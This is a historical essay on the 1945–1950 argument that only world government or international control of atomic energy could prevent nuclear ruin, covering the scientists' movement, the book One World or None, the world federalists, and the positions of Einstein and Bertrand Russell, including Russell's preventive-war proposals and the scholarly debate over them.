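# "One World or None": the claim of 1945–1950 that only world government could prevent nuclear ruin

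## The bomb, the scientists and the campaign of 1945–1950

*One World or None* is a 1946 book of essays on the atomic bomb, most of them by scientists. Its title sums up a campaign of 1945–1950 in which many leading physicists, along with senators, judges, editors and novelists, argued that civilization could not survive atomic weapons unless states gave up part of their independence. In the strong version of the argument, this meant world government, an authority above all states that makes binding law and holds the decisive armed force. In the weaker version, it meant international control, under which an international body would own or supervise atomic materials and plants while states otherwise kept their sovereignty. Governments adopted neither, and as of late 2026 no nuclear war has followed.

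Both versions, which together make up the necessity claim, state a necessary condition, something without which an outcome cannot occur. A sufficient condition brings the outcome about by itself. Fuel is necessary for driving a petrol car but not sufficient, because the car won't start if its battery is dead. Likewise, someone who called world government necessary for survival did not promise that it would secure survival. The claim would still stand if a world government broke down in an atomic civil war. Survival without world government, or without international control for the weaker version, counts against the claim.

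### The weapon

The bombs of 1945 drew their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, each able to split another nucleus. In a small lump of metal, most neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain quantity and density, the critical mass, each fission causes on average more than one further fission. The number of fissions then grows exponentially, through about eighty generations in roughly a millionth of a second. A bomb designer has to keep the material below that point until the chosen moment, then bring it together before it blows itself apart. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel, and the Nagasaki bomb squeezed a ball of plutonium with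 conventional explosives.

Obtaining the fissile material was harder. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and plutonium has to be made in a reactor, so either route required very large plants. Proposals for international control could therefore rely on inspecting those plants.

On 6 August 1945 a single American B-29 dropped one bomb on Hiroshima that exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. Three days later another aircraft dropped a somewhat stronger one on Nagasaki. Aerial photographs of Hiroshima showed destruction out to about 7,000 feet, a little over two kilometres. Estimates of deaths in the two cities by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000. The firebombing of Tokyo that March had killed people on a comparable scale but had taken nearly three hundred bombers.

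A thermonuclear or hydrogen bomb adds fusion, the joining of light nuclei such as those of the heavy forms of hydrogen. Fusion needs extreme heat and pressure, so the design uses radiation from a fission bomb to compress and ignite a separate stage of fusion fuel. Fission bombs have a practical limit to their power, because too much fissile metal in one casing is hard to keep below the critical mass. Designers can enlarge the fusion stage much more freely. The first full-scale American test, in November 1952, released about 10 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), some 700 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. No such weapon existed during the campaign, whose arguments mostly concerned fission bombs.

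### The dates and the arsenal

The main public events of the period came in this order:

- **26 June 1945.** Fifty states sign the Charter of the United Nations, three weeks before the first atomic test. It gives each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) a veto over all but procedural decisions, so that none of them need fear enforcement against itself.
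- **November 1945.** Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, establish the Federation of Atomic Scientists in Washington.
- **24 January 1946.** The UN General Assembly, in its first resolution, creates the UN Atomic Energy Commission. In June the United States presents to it the Baruch Plan, a proposal for international control.
- **29 August 1949.** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
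- **31 January 1950.** President Truman announces that the United States will go ahead with work on the hydrogen bomb.

Over the same years the American arsenal grew from almost nothing. The official counts below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), which first made public the totals from 1949 onward.

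| Year | US nuclear weapons | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

Older reference works give higher numbers. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of historical statistics, lists 6 weapons in 1945, 32 in 1947 and 369 in 1950. The declassified series is more trustworthy because it is based on the government's own stockpile records, but even that series makes the early force look readier than it was. The historian David Rosenberg estimated that in early 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled, according to a history of the weapons programme in the document archive of ICAAD, a legal advocacy group.

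When the scientists published their warning in 1946, the world's entire nuclear arsenal was about nine weapons, all American. They were warning about the much larger arsenals they expected, which were later built. By 1960 the United States had 18,638 weapons with a combined yield of about 20,500 megatons, an average of 1.1 megatons per weapon, up from roughly 0.03 in 1950. The U.S. count peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, put the world peak at more than 70,000 warheads, in the mid-1980s. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, recalls that the physicist I. I. Rabi, who had advised the wartime project, later drove through Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, saw building after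 building, and remarked that "we never intended this".

### The scientists organize

Some of the people building the bomb worried about its politics before anyone had used it. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), an undergraduate thesis that relies on Alice Kimball Smith's standard history of the movement, describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project to prevent an arms race. They refused. In June 1945 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed the Franck Report, asking the government to consider not using the bomb at all and calling for international control after the war. The report also had little effect.

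A bill in Congress led scientists who had worried privately to organize. In October 1945 the War Department put forward the May-Johnson Bill, which would have given a part-time commission sweeping power over nuclear research and set prison terms of up to thirty years for disclosing information with intent to harm the United States. Many of the younger scientists saw it as military control in peacetime and as a signal to other countries that an arms race had begun. By 31 October people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to set up the federation. Their opposition essentially killed the bill by December, and in August 1946 Congress passed a substitute that put atomic energy under civilian control. These victories help to explain why the scientists thought they might also win the larger argument.

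The movement consisted mostly of junior scientists. Of the twenty-three delegates at the federation's Washington office in November 1945, only six were thirty-five or older. The senior scientists who already advised the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Arthur Compton, stayed outside the movement. William Higinbotham, the federation's first chairman, wanted scientists from outside the Manhattan Project to join, so he opened membership to them through a broader body, the Federation of American Scientists. It later absorbed the original federation.

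Drueding finds that the early groups agreed on two points. There was no atomic secret to keep, because any capable country could repeat the work, and international control, "perhaps even a world government", was the only way to prevent an arms race. The scientists' movement as a whole firmly believed that international control was necessary, but held less firmly that world government was. Some members did pursue the question of world government. In 1945 four men who had worked on the project wrote to 154 public figures to ask their views on the prospects for one, and they released a report on the answers in 1947, according to a collection description at SNAC, an online catalogue of archival records.

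A separate organization, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, raised money for the movement. Albert Einstein chaired it from 1946. He had not worked on the bomb, but no scientist was better known, and his appeal that "a new type of thinking is essential if mankind is to survive" went out in the movement's name. He wanted a world government, which was more than the movement as a whole asked for.

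By 1950 political pressure and a lack of money had more or less closed the movement down. Talks at the United Nations had stalled, and from 1947 scientists who had been politically active on the left found it increasingly hard to get security clearances. Edward Condon, head of the National Bureau of Standards and a prominent figure in the movement, spent years under suspicion after the House Committee on Un-American Activities took up his case.

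### The book and the film

The federation's first formal publication was also its greatest success. Masters and Way (1946) edited *One World or None*, a collection subtitled "A Report to the Public on the Full Meaning of the Atomic Bomb", with a foreword by Bohr and an introduction by Compton. It was a large, illustrated paperback of 79 pages. Ivan Oelrich writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None*, his introduction to a later reprint, that the original cost one dollar and sold a hundred thousand copies. The New Press, which published the reprint, says in its *One World or None* that the original was a *New York Times* bestseller.

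The reviewer for *Time*'s science pages counted seventeen contributors, five of them Nobel prizewinners, and called the book a preview of World War III. He picked out mostly descriptions and forecasts, including one that a bomb bursting half a mile above Gramercy Park in Manhattan would kill 300,000 people. General H. H. Arnold, the wartime head of the American air forces, estimated that if his B-29s had carried atomic bombs from the start, they could have done all their damage to Japan in one day, with about $200 million worth of bombs. The radar specialist Louis Ridenour explained why even elaborate defences would let a good proportion of the bombs through. Condon wrote that saboteurs could hide a bomb equivalent to twenty thousand tons of TNT under the counter of a sweet shop, and that a country that tried to guard against this would have to become a police state.

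Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe wrote that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stealing anything. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about three and a half years after the book appeared. This supports the warning against relying on an American monopoly, but it is weak evidence that a country could succeed that quickly without stealing, because spies had given Soviet designers detailed plans of the Nagasaki bomb.

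The contributors differed on remedies, as the table of contents alone shows. The book has fifteen chapters (Morrison, Shapley and colleagues, 1946). The early ones, on the effects of a bomb on a city, nuclear energy in the stars, the physics of fission and the future of atomic power, are mainly informative. The proposals come toward the end. The chemist Irving Langmuir wrote "An atomic arms race and its alternatives". Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, wrote "Can we avert an arms race by an inspection system?" The newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann contributed "International control of atomic energy", Einstein followed with "The way out", and the federation closed the book with "Survival is at stake".

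Oelrich describes some of the proposals behind those titles. Einstein wanted an armed force above the nations. Szilard wanted scientists answerable to no single country to monitor armaments. The federation's founders wanted to put existing weapons under international observation, then under international control, and finally to destroy them, with the nuclear industry open enough that nobody could build bombs in secret. Only Einstein's proposal put a decisive armed force above states, and a reader could accept the founders' programme without wanting a world state, so the book's title offered a starker choice than many of its pages did. Oelrich also considers it a weakness that none of the contributors foresaw a world split between two great powers. They seem to have pictured several wary nuclear states in shifting alliances, as in Europe before 1914, and they expected deterrence, the prevention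 of an attack by the threat of unacceptable retaliation, to work less reliably than it later seemed to.

The federation also made a short film with the same title, presumably to go with the book. It worked with the National Committee on Atomic Information, its arm for reaching the press and the public. When a staff member came across the film on YouTube some sixty years later, nobody working at the federation had heard of it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Old Anti-nuclear Movie from FAS*.

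### The world federalists and public opinion

A separate movement, older than the bomb, called for world government outright. The Harvard Crimson's *One Worlders* (1955) dates its American beginnings to the late 1930s and to *Union Now*, in which Clarence Streit proposed a federal union of the North Atlantic democracies with a common citizenship, currency and defence force. SNAC's *United World Federalists (U.S.). New York State Branch* dates an organization called World Federalists to 1941. These people had reached their conclusion from the experience of ordinary war. Hiroshima gave them urgency and a much larger audience, so some of the support for the claim that only world government could prevent nuclear ruin came from people who had favoured world government before the bomb.

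In early October 1945 twenty prominent Americans, including the Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts, Senator J. W. Fulbright, the novelist Thomas Mann and Einstein, called for a "Federal Constitution of the World", as the historian Lawrence Wittner writes at History News Network. The same month five groups merged in Cleveland to form World Federalists, U.S.A., according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *World Federalist Association*. In February 1947 that body joined several others at Asheville, North Carolina, where 327 delegates founded the United World Federalists. Two weeks later *Atomized or Organized*, an article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, blamed the movement's earlier weakness on its divisions, on the hostility of many groups to the United Nations, and on a feeling that the movement was a screen for anti-Russian policy. The new organization meant to work through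 the UN and to include the Soviet Union.

Its declaration of November 1947 states the strong version of the necessity claim: "world peace can be created and maintained only under a world federal government". The text appears in *The U.S. Campaign for Democratic World Federation* (Flax, 2022). Bob Flax, who directs the successor organization, also counts resolutions in favour of a world federal government from 23 state legislatures.

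According to History News Network, the organization had 47,000 members in 720 chapters by 1949. The socialist writer Hal Draper, a critic, reported in June of that year that it claimed about 30,000 or 40,000 (Draper 1949). Even 47,000 members would be only about three in every ten thousand Americans.

Polls suggest much wider sympathy, though their meaning depends heavily on the wording. In 1946, according to Gallup's *Timeline Of Polling History*, 54 per cent of Americans wanted the United Nations strengthened "with power to control armed forces of all nations, including the U.S." The quoted words cover armed force but leave out the power to make binding law, which is the other half of world government. In January 1947 the Asheville newspaper reported that polls showed more than half of Americans in favour of "some form of international plan of government". Mountain Xpress reprints the phrase,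 which could cover nearly anything from a stronger UN to a world state.

Ignorance of the bomb does not explain these answers. Surveys in the summer of 1946 found that 98 per cent of Americans had heard of it, according to an article of the time republished by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Eberhart 2020). In a 1945 Gallup poll, 65 per cent said that the United States would not be able to keep the secret of making the bomb, which was the scientists' first premise. But people's agreement when a pollster raises a subject is weak evidence of how much they care about it.

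## The case that only world government could prevent atomic ruin

Supporters of world government rarely set out their reasoning step by step, but most of them relied on the same six premises:

1. The United States cannot keep the method of making atomic bombs to itself.
2. No defence can reliably stop an atomic attack.
3. Sovereign states that are able to build the bomb will build it.
4. Armed sovereign states eventually fight each other.
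5. A war fought with atomic bombs would be ruinous.
6. Only an authority above states, holding the decisive armed force, can stop them from fighting.

If all six premises are true, ruin will come sooner or later unless people set up a world government. The first five merely describe a danger, so someone could accept them and still reject the conclusion by naming something else that would keep states from fighting. The claim that world government is necessary therefore depends heavily on the word "only" in the sixth.

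### What supported the premises

The claim that the secret would not last had the best support. Norman Cousins, editor of the American weekly *Saturday Review*, argued in *Modern Man Is Obsolete* (1945) that no power had ever kept a new weapon to itself, because other countries sooner or later learned the principles or invented an equivalent. His editorial appeared in the magazine twelve days after Hiroshima, and he expanded it into a small book because readers wanted the text in permanent form, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Modern Man Is Obsolete*. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, Einstein responded to the objection that no other country could afford such a project. He wrote that a country needed people, materials and a decision to use them, and that money was not what counted.

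A New Zealand newspaper gave that title to Einstein's article in the November 1945 *Atlantic Monthly*. Einstein had told his views to the radio commentator Raymond Swing, who wrote them up, and Time's *Einstein on Politics* called the result "ghost-written". Time also reported that the article's repeated references to "the secret" displeased other scientists, who had worked hard to persuade the public that there was no lasting secret to keep.

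The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), an editorial in the left-wing American weekly, held that no physical protection against the bomb would ever be possible. It predicted that rockets like the German V-2 would carry atomic bombs to their targets, guided by radar, although a V-2 could carry only about one ton and the Hiroshima bomb weighed more than four. But the argument also applied to bombers. In the war that had just ended, an air defence that shot down nine bombers in ten would have been a triumph. If a hundred bombers each carried an atomic bomb, the same defence would let ten through, enough to ruin ten cities.

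The same editorial explained why other states would arm. It asked Americans to imagine how an Anglo-American monopoly looked from Moscow or Chungking, then the Chinese capital. Any country shut out of the knowledge would speed up its own work, because nobody would trust a rival with the means of total destruction. Political scientists now call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. Some of the editorial's facts were wrong. It described Germany as "on the edge of success" before its defeat, but German physicists never got a reactor to work. The argument still holds, because it depends on what states would want once they knew that a bomb could be built.

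The main evidence for the premise that armed states eventually fight was history. Cousins counted only 300 years without war in all of recorded history. Citing the biologist Julian Huxley, he said he did not think people had an instinct for war, but he thought competition between nations would have the same effect. Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publicist, had a more general theory. He argued in *The Anatomy of Peace* that groups of people fight when each holds sovereign power, and stop when a higher authority takes over that power, as kingdoms had done with warring cities and barons. Reves wrote most of the book before Hiroshima, so his theory did not depend on the bomb or set a deadline for preventing atomic war. Einstein, who had reached a similar view himself, recommended the book in his article and told Reves in a letter that it might avert an atomic world war. Einstein wrote that the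 bomb had "not created a new problem" but had made an existing one more urgent, because wars were inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations existed.

Einstein added that he was not saying when war would come, only that it was sure to. If the probability that a nuclear war begins in a given year is always *h*, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as the years pass, however small *h* is. In that sense war is sure to come, but how soon depends on *h*. The chance of fifty years without nuclear war is about half of one per cent if *h* is 10 per cent, and about 60 per cent if *h* is 1 per cent. If states could keep reducing the yearly probability, war might never come. So the historical record of frequent wars could support the premise only if the bomb did not make states much more careful.

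The claim that only a world government could prevent atomic ruin had the weakest support. *The Nation*'s writer pointed out that the UN Charter exempted the great powers from its own rules, so any one of them could use the bomb to threaten everyone else. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, quotes a private letter of September 1945 in which the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that agreements not to use the bomb were pointless because states would not keep them. These are good reasons to doubt the United Nations of 1945 and promises not to use the bomb, but they don't rule out every other arrangement. Einstein (1947) himself left room for one, at least for a time, when he wrote in *Atomic War or Peace* that the United States had to stockpile bombs to deter an atomic attack. He still thought that only a "supranational regime of law" could maintain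 peace.

### Three meanings of "survive"

Nearly all of these writers said that survival was at stake, but they had different things in mind.

Cousins wrote that if people went on competing as they always had, the result would be "complete obliteration of the human species". He gave no estimate of how many bombs that would take. He also wondered whether war might return the earth to a blazing mass at fifty million degrees, as some people feared would happen if a chain reaction spread beyond the bomb. Einstein dismissed this fear in 1947, arguing that if an atomic explosion could set off such a reaction, the cosmic rays that constantly strike the earth would already have done so.

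Russell thought civilization might not survive an atomic war. His first article on the bomb appeared in the Glasgow weekly *Forward* on 18 August 1945, and the Bertrand Russell Research Centre has published the manuscript text with notes. He wrote that "either we shall all perish" or acquire some common sense, but he went on to describe a future in which some people survived. If both sides used atomic bombs, all their large cities, laboratories and centres of government would be destroyed. The survivors would live in small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages, and would presumably lack the skill to make more bombs. By 1947 Einstein similarly expected that "little civilization would survive" another war.

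In 1945, however, Einstein wrote that an atomic war might kill perhaps two thirds of the people on earth, but that enough thinking people and books would remain to start again, and "civilisation could be restored". Taken literally, this falls short of the claim that world government was necessary, because civilization could eventually survive an atomic war even without a world government to prevent it. He had sounded less hopeful only weeks earlier, when he told an interviewer that a world government was "the only salvation for civilization and the human race", as Wittner recounts in *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*.

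A war that killed two thirds of humanity would be reason enough to want a world government, even if civilization survived. But the different meanings of "ruin" need different evidence. Killing that many people would take many more bombs than existed in 1945, and extinction would require some way of killing people who lived far from any target. None of these articles described such a method in any detail.

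### Deadlines and institutions

The deadline in the public articles of 1945 was the end of the American monopoly, and none of them gave a date for the war itself. *The Nation*'s writer thought that the secret would "not last much longer", and Einstein thought that the United States would not have it "for very long". Cousins argued that people had once had time to adapt to their inventions, but that modern communication and weapons were so fast that decision and execution were nearly simultaneous, so people would have to change "immediately".

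Einstein also rejected gradual steps because he thought that while the United States took them, it would keep the bomb secret without giving other countries a convincing reason. Those countries would grow afraid and suspicious, relations between the rival powers would worsen, and people who believed they were slowly approaching peace would be helping to bring on war. He thought the United States should announce at once that it was ready to give the secret to a world government.

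Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of time. Wittner writes that Rabinowitch, in a statement prepared for the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, argued that a world government was unlikely to arrive before the arms race became acutely dangerous, and that international control was therefore the urgent task. A short deadline made it harder to believe that states would agree to a world government in time, so Einstein's argument needed something that would make them act unusually fast.

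Many of the campaigners hoped that fear would lead people to accept world government. On 12 August 1945 Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, said in a radio broadcast that the bomb might be "the good news of damnation", a phrase he took from the French writer Léon Bloy. Bloy had thought that only the fear of hell would make people behave well, and Hutchins hoped that the bomb might frighten them into creating a world society. According to Wittner's account at ZNetwork, Hutchins had not had much hope for a world state until that week. Cousins wanted to keep the danger in the public's mind for the same reason. Harold Urey, a Nobel prizewinning chemist who had worked on separating uranium for the bomb and also campaigned for world government, published a magazine article in January 1946 titled "I'm a Frightened Man". But two years into the atomic age Einstein wrote that the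 public had heard the warning, done nothing about it and largely put it out of mind.

In his 1945 article, Einstein proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain found a world government and hand over all their military strength to it. The Soviet Union would write the first draft of the constitution, to ease its distrust, and one negotiator from each country would settle the text, because he thought six or seven people would probably fail. Smaller states could join later or stay out. The new government could intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority, and he named Spain and Argentina. He accepted that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but he did not think conditions there threatened world peace in themselves, and he did not want to wait until all three founders were equally free. His plan would have been useless without the Soviet Union, but exempting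 it made the rule on intervention look arbitrary.

Hutchins went further than the other campaigners in working out a constitution. He set up and led the Committee to Frame a World Constitution, which published its draft in 1948. The preamble declared that "the age of nations must end and the era of humanity begin". The committee wanted to secure justice and human advancement as well as peace, whereas Einstein said in 1947 that he would prefer an authority limited to security.

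The main articles compare as follows.

| Article | What ruin meant | How soon | Institution demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cousins, August 1945 | Extinction of the species | No date, but people must change "immediately" | A world government to police the atom |
| The Nation, August 1945 | The end of civilization, perhaps of the world | The secret will not last much longer | A world government with final control of atomic energy |
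| Russell, August 1945 | Scattered farming communities, as in the Dark Ages | A few years in which to act | An international authority that alone may make bombs and holds all uranium |
| Einstein, November 1945 | Perhaps two thirds of people dead, but civilization recoverable | No date for war, but the monopoly will be short | A world government holding all the military strength of its three founders |
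| Einstein, November 1947 | Little civilization left | A Soviet bomb "within a short time" | A pooled military force, preferably through a stronger UN, without the Soviet Union if it refuses |

### Russell and the use of force

If ruin is certain without a world authority, using force to create one can look like the lesser evil. Let *L* be the loss from a future war in which both sides have atomic bombs, and *p* the probability of that war if nobody acts. Let *S* be the smaller loss from a short war fought now, and *q* the probability that an ultimatum to the Soviet Union leads to one. If either Soviet consent or an American victory would end the danger, the ultimatum has the lower expected loss whenever *q* × *S* is less than *p* × *L*. Someone who thinks that *p* is close to 1 and that *L* is the end of civilization will accept a very high risk of war now. If *p* is one in ten, the ultimatum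 averts only a tenth of the expected loss it would avert if the future war were certain, and the risk may no longer be worth taking.

Russell never wrote the argument out in this form, but he reasoned along these lines for several years. In the *Forward* article he preferred an international authority that states would create by consent, but feared that this was "Utopian" because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would pool its weapons. He then considered whether the Americans could use their temporary superiority to insist that every country either disarm or enter a close military alliance with them. "If one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief", he wrote, and would end in American victory. He thought this less desirable than consent but better than the end of civilized life, and he feared that "respect for international justice" would prevent the United States from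 doing it.

Russell's private views were darker. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, quotes a letter of 1 September 1945 in which Russell told his friend Gamel Brenan that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and established an empire by means of the bomb. He added that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

Seven weeks later he publicly advocated something close to it. In *Cavalcade*, a British weekly, he proposed a confederation of states that the Soviet Union would have to join, and argued that a war to compel it could be justified on four conditions. The state had to refuse all peaceful persuasion, the war had to be winnable without complete exhaustion, the world government had to be democratic, and the aim had to be a system that made wars less likely. If the Soviet Union still refused after being given time to consider,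 he wrote, "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find". In the same article he proposed a much milder fallback, in which the United States would keep its monopoly and protect any country that joined an alliance with it and agreed not to make bombs. Perkins thinks this anticipated NATO.

The short war Russell imagined required atomic bombs that the United States hardly had in those years. Perkins, who defends Russell on much else, agrees with an earlier scholar, Douglas Lackey, that Russell got the facts wrong about whether such a war could be won.

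Over the next three years Russell kept to the plan while losing confidence that a threat alone would work. Perkins follows the change through more than a dozen public statements:

- **December 1947.** Russell tells the Royal Empire Society that the West should form an alliance powerful enough to say to the Soviet Union "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He is inclined to think that it would give in.
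- **March 1948.** After the communist coup in Czechoslovakia he still recommends the threat, but offers "no opinion" on whether it would succeed.
- **May 1948.** In a private letter to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, he writes that "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established", and that he does not expect the Russians to yield without war.
- **September 1948.** He thinks it improbable that a world government can come about except by force, but urges people to go on looking for ways to make war less likely.

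The May letter was the bleakest of these statements. Blitz quotes a passage in which Russell predicted that the war would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", but wrote that it would still be worthwhile. In 1945 he had envisaged a brief war, but now he was willing to give up a large part of the civilization that the policy was supposed to save.

Yet in April 1948, a month before that letter, he had published an article in the literary magazine *Horizon* that listed six possible futures. His first choice was a division of the world into two zones that left each other alone, and his second was an early war ending in American victory. The division was a possible substitute for world government. He thought it unlikely, but it is close to what happened over the next forty years.

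The best-known episode was Russell's talk at Westminster School in London on 20 November 1948. He recommended strengthening the Western alliance until the Russians saw that they could not win a war. When someone then asked about Britain's chances in another war, he said there were three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war afterwards with frightful destruction, or submission. He called submission unthinkable and said the choice between the two wars seemed clear. Newspapers reported that he had called for an immediate attack.

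### Denials, admissions and the scholars

Russell denied this within days, writing to *The Observer* that he had not urged immediate war but had urged the democracies to be ready to use force. According to Andrew Bone, an editor of Russell's papers, the Cambridge University Labour Club, of which Russell was president, nevertheless voted 28 to 8 in November 1950 to condemn his statements on "the desirability of a preventive war". In 1951 Russell admitted in the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped to bring the Russians to accept international control "by threats". Two years later he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention".

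Russell's account changed after Marseille published the 1948 letter in 1954. In 1959 John Freeman asked him on BBC television whether he had advocated preventive war. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it", Russell replied. He said he had expected the Russians to give way, but that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Soon afterwards he wrote that when he made his 1953 denial he had completely forgotten holding such views. This is hard to believe, because the 1953 letter itself referred readers to his 1951 admission.

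Scholars disagree about what Russell advocated and why he later gave such confused accounts of it. Perkins distinguishes an unconditional call for war from a call for war unless the Soviet Union agrees to international control, and divides conditional calls by whether the speaker expects it to agree. He thinks Russell never called for war unconditionally. From 1945 to 1947, in his view, Russell publicly advocated a conditional war that he expected to avoid, and the letter to Marseille is the only place where he clearly advocated a conditional war that he expected to happen. Lackey replies that the condition makes almost no difference if the ultimatum demands that a state give up its sovereignty, since no government could be expected to accept. Perkins objects that the Soviet Union would have given up only the right to arm and make war, and could have kept its form of government.

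Blitz is more sympathetic. He argues that Russell threatened war to prevent it, and compares him to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession, rather than a prosecutor who demands it after the verdict and actually wants it. He contrasts Russell with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly said of the Soviet Union, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The Soviet government could have satisfied Russell by accepting his terms, but nothing it did could have satisfied von Neumann. Perkins has since replied that he agrees with most of this and does not mind whether people call the policy preventive war, as long as they understand what Russell proposed.

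Russell's biographers are less forgiving of the denials. Ronald Clark concluded that Russell wanted to hide his warlike period once he had become a leader of the peace movement, while Ray Monk concluded that he was protecting his standing with the Labour Party. Perkins thinks the letter to Marseille embarrassed Russell, so he admitted to a milder version of it and blamed his memory. Blitz thinks Russell was tired of the question and admitted to more than he had actually said.

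Perkins and Blitz are right that Russell never publicly called for an unconditional attack, but his policy was more than a bluff. He told Freeman that a threat requires a willingness to carry it out, and his remark about finding a *casus belli* suggests that he had thought about how a war might begin. His condition was also demanding. The Soviet Union refused the American plan for international control, so a government that had followed his advice would have had to choose between war and backing down.

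Burnham, a former Trotskyist who had become a leading anti-communist, took a position similar to Russell's. He argued in *The Struggle for the World* (1947) that there were only two real possibilities for the near future: either the communists would conquer the world or the United States would lead a democratic world order backed by the atomic bomb. American officials also considered preventive war. NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950, rejected it, partly because the shock of having launched a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" (quoted in Blitz) and partly because a satisfactory international order would be hard to build afterwards.

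### Einstein's plan to begin without the Soviet Union

Einstein responded differently to the same obstacle. By November 1947 he accepted that Soviet leaders would do everything they could to prevent a world government, because they believed their social system could not survive inside one. He proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, forming the world government without it. He again told his views to Swing, and the Emergency Committee, which he chaired, reprinted the resulting article, *Atomic War or Peace*, to encourage public discussion.

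He tried to design this partial world government so that it would not look like an alliance against the Soviet Union. It would keep no military secrets, and Soviet observers could attend every session at which it drafted laws or decided policy. A country that stayed out would suffer no penalty and could join at any time. Members would pool all their forces except local police and station them in mixed units away from home, as the Austro-Hungarian Empire had done with its regiments. He hoped Soviet leaders would change their minds as they saw their security improve, but four prominent Soviet scientists publicly rejected his ideas by the end of the year.

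Russell had no faith in this approach. He wrote to Einstein the same month that the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one", was to frighten Russia. Einstein annotated one of Russell's articles that year. Blitz uses these notes in a separate study of the two men to trace their disagreement over the roles of the two great powers. They did not work together on the question again until 1955.

Blitz thinks that Einstein's plan put off the main problem. If the Soviet Union stayed outside the federation, the world would still contain two heavily armed sovereign powers, the condition that Einstein had said made war inevitable. Einstein argued that a large and varied federation would be less aggressive than a single state and harder to defeat. That might reduce the danger for a while, but by his own reasoning the danger would remain until the Soviet Union joined.

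He acknowledged "great peril" in starting without the Soviet Union, and since he would not allow members to leave, he accepted that a civil war was possible. In 1945 he had written that he of course feared the tyranny of a world government but feared another war more. He also believed that a world government would come in any case. If it did not come by agreement, the victor of the next war would impose it and would have to keep the human race permanently under arms to maintain it.

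## The case for international control without a world state

Einstein and Russell wanted to stop states from fighting each other. Supporters of international control accepted most of the same premises but aimed to stop states from having atomic bombs, which they considered a smaller task. They thought an international body could take charge of the uranium and the large plants while every state kept its army, its laws and its foreign policy, so governments would have to give up much less than under a world state.

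Supporters of this position knew that states would still be free to go to war, and that in a long war any industrial country could start making bombs again. So the most careful supporters did not promise to make atomic war impossible. They hoped to prevent a surprise attack, to stop competition over atomic energy from causing a war, and to give other countries time to react if a state broke the rules.

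### Bohr, the Franck Report and Szilard

Bohr made this argument in 1944, before anyone had a bomb, when he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarizes the memorandum he prepared for Roosevelt. Bohr saw international control as the only way to prevent an arms race, and he asked for a complete exchange of information, some "guarantee of common security" and cooperation among scientists. He did not explain how anyone would check compliance, who would hold the raw materials or what would happen to existing plants and weapons.

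The timing mattered more than these details, because an offer made before the bomb existed would have required the United States to give up little, and the Soviet Union could not easily have mistaken it for a threat. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe he had mainly led the president to suspect that he might be a security risk.

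Two senior American science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, made a similar case to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that September. They told him that other countries could catch up within four years and recommended sharing everything except manufacturing and military details. The first Soviet test came just under five years later.

The next warning came in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), officially the Manhattan Project's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems*. The committee had seven members at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and Rabinowitch. They wrote in the summary that the American monopoly could not last for "more than a few years" and that, without effective international control, an arms race was certain to follow as soon as other countries learned that the weapon existed.

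The committee used this forecast to argue against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank, quotes the central passage, which says that the world would find it hard to trust a country "capable of secretly preparing and suddenly releasing a weapon" if it then proposed to abolish such weapons by agreement. The scientists suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations instead. They also said that rationing uranium ore might be the simplest way to limit what any country could build.

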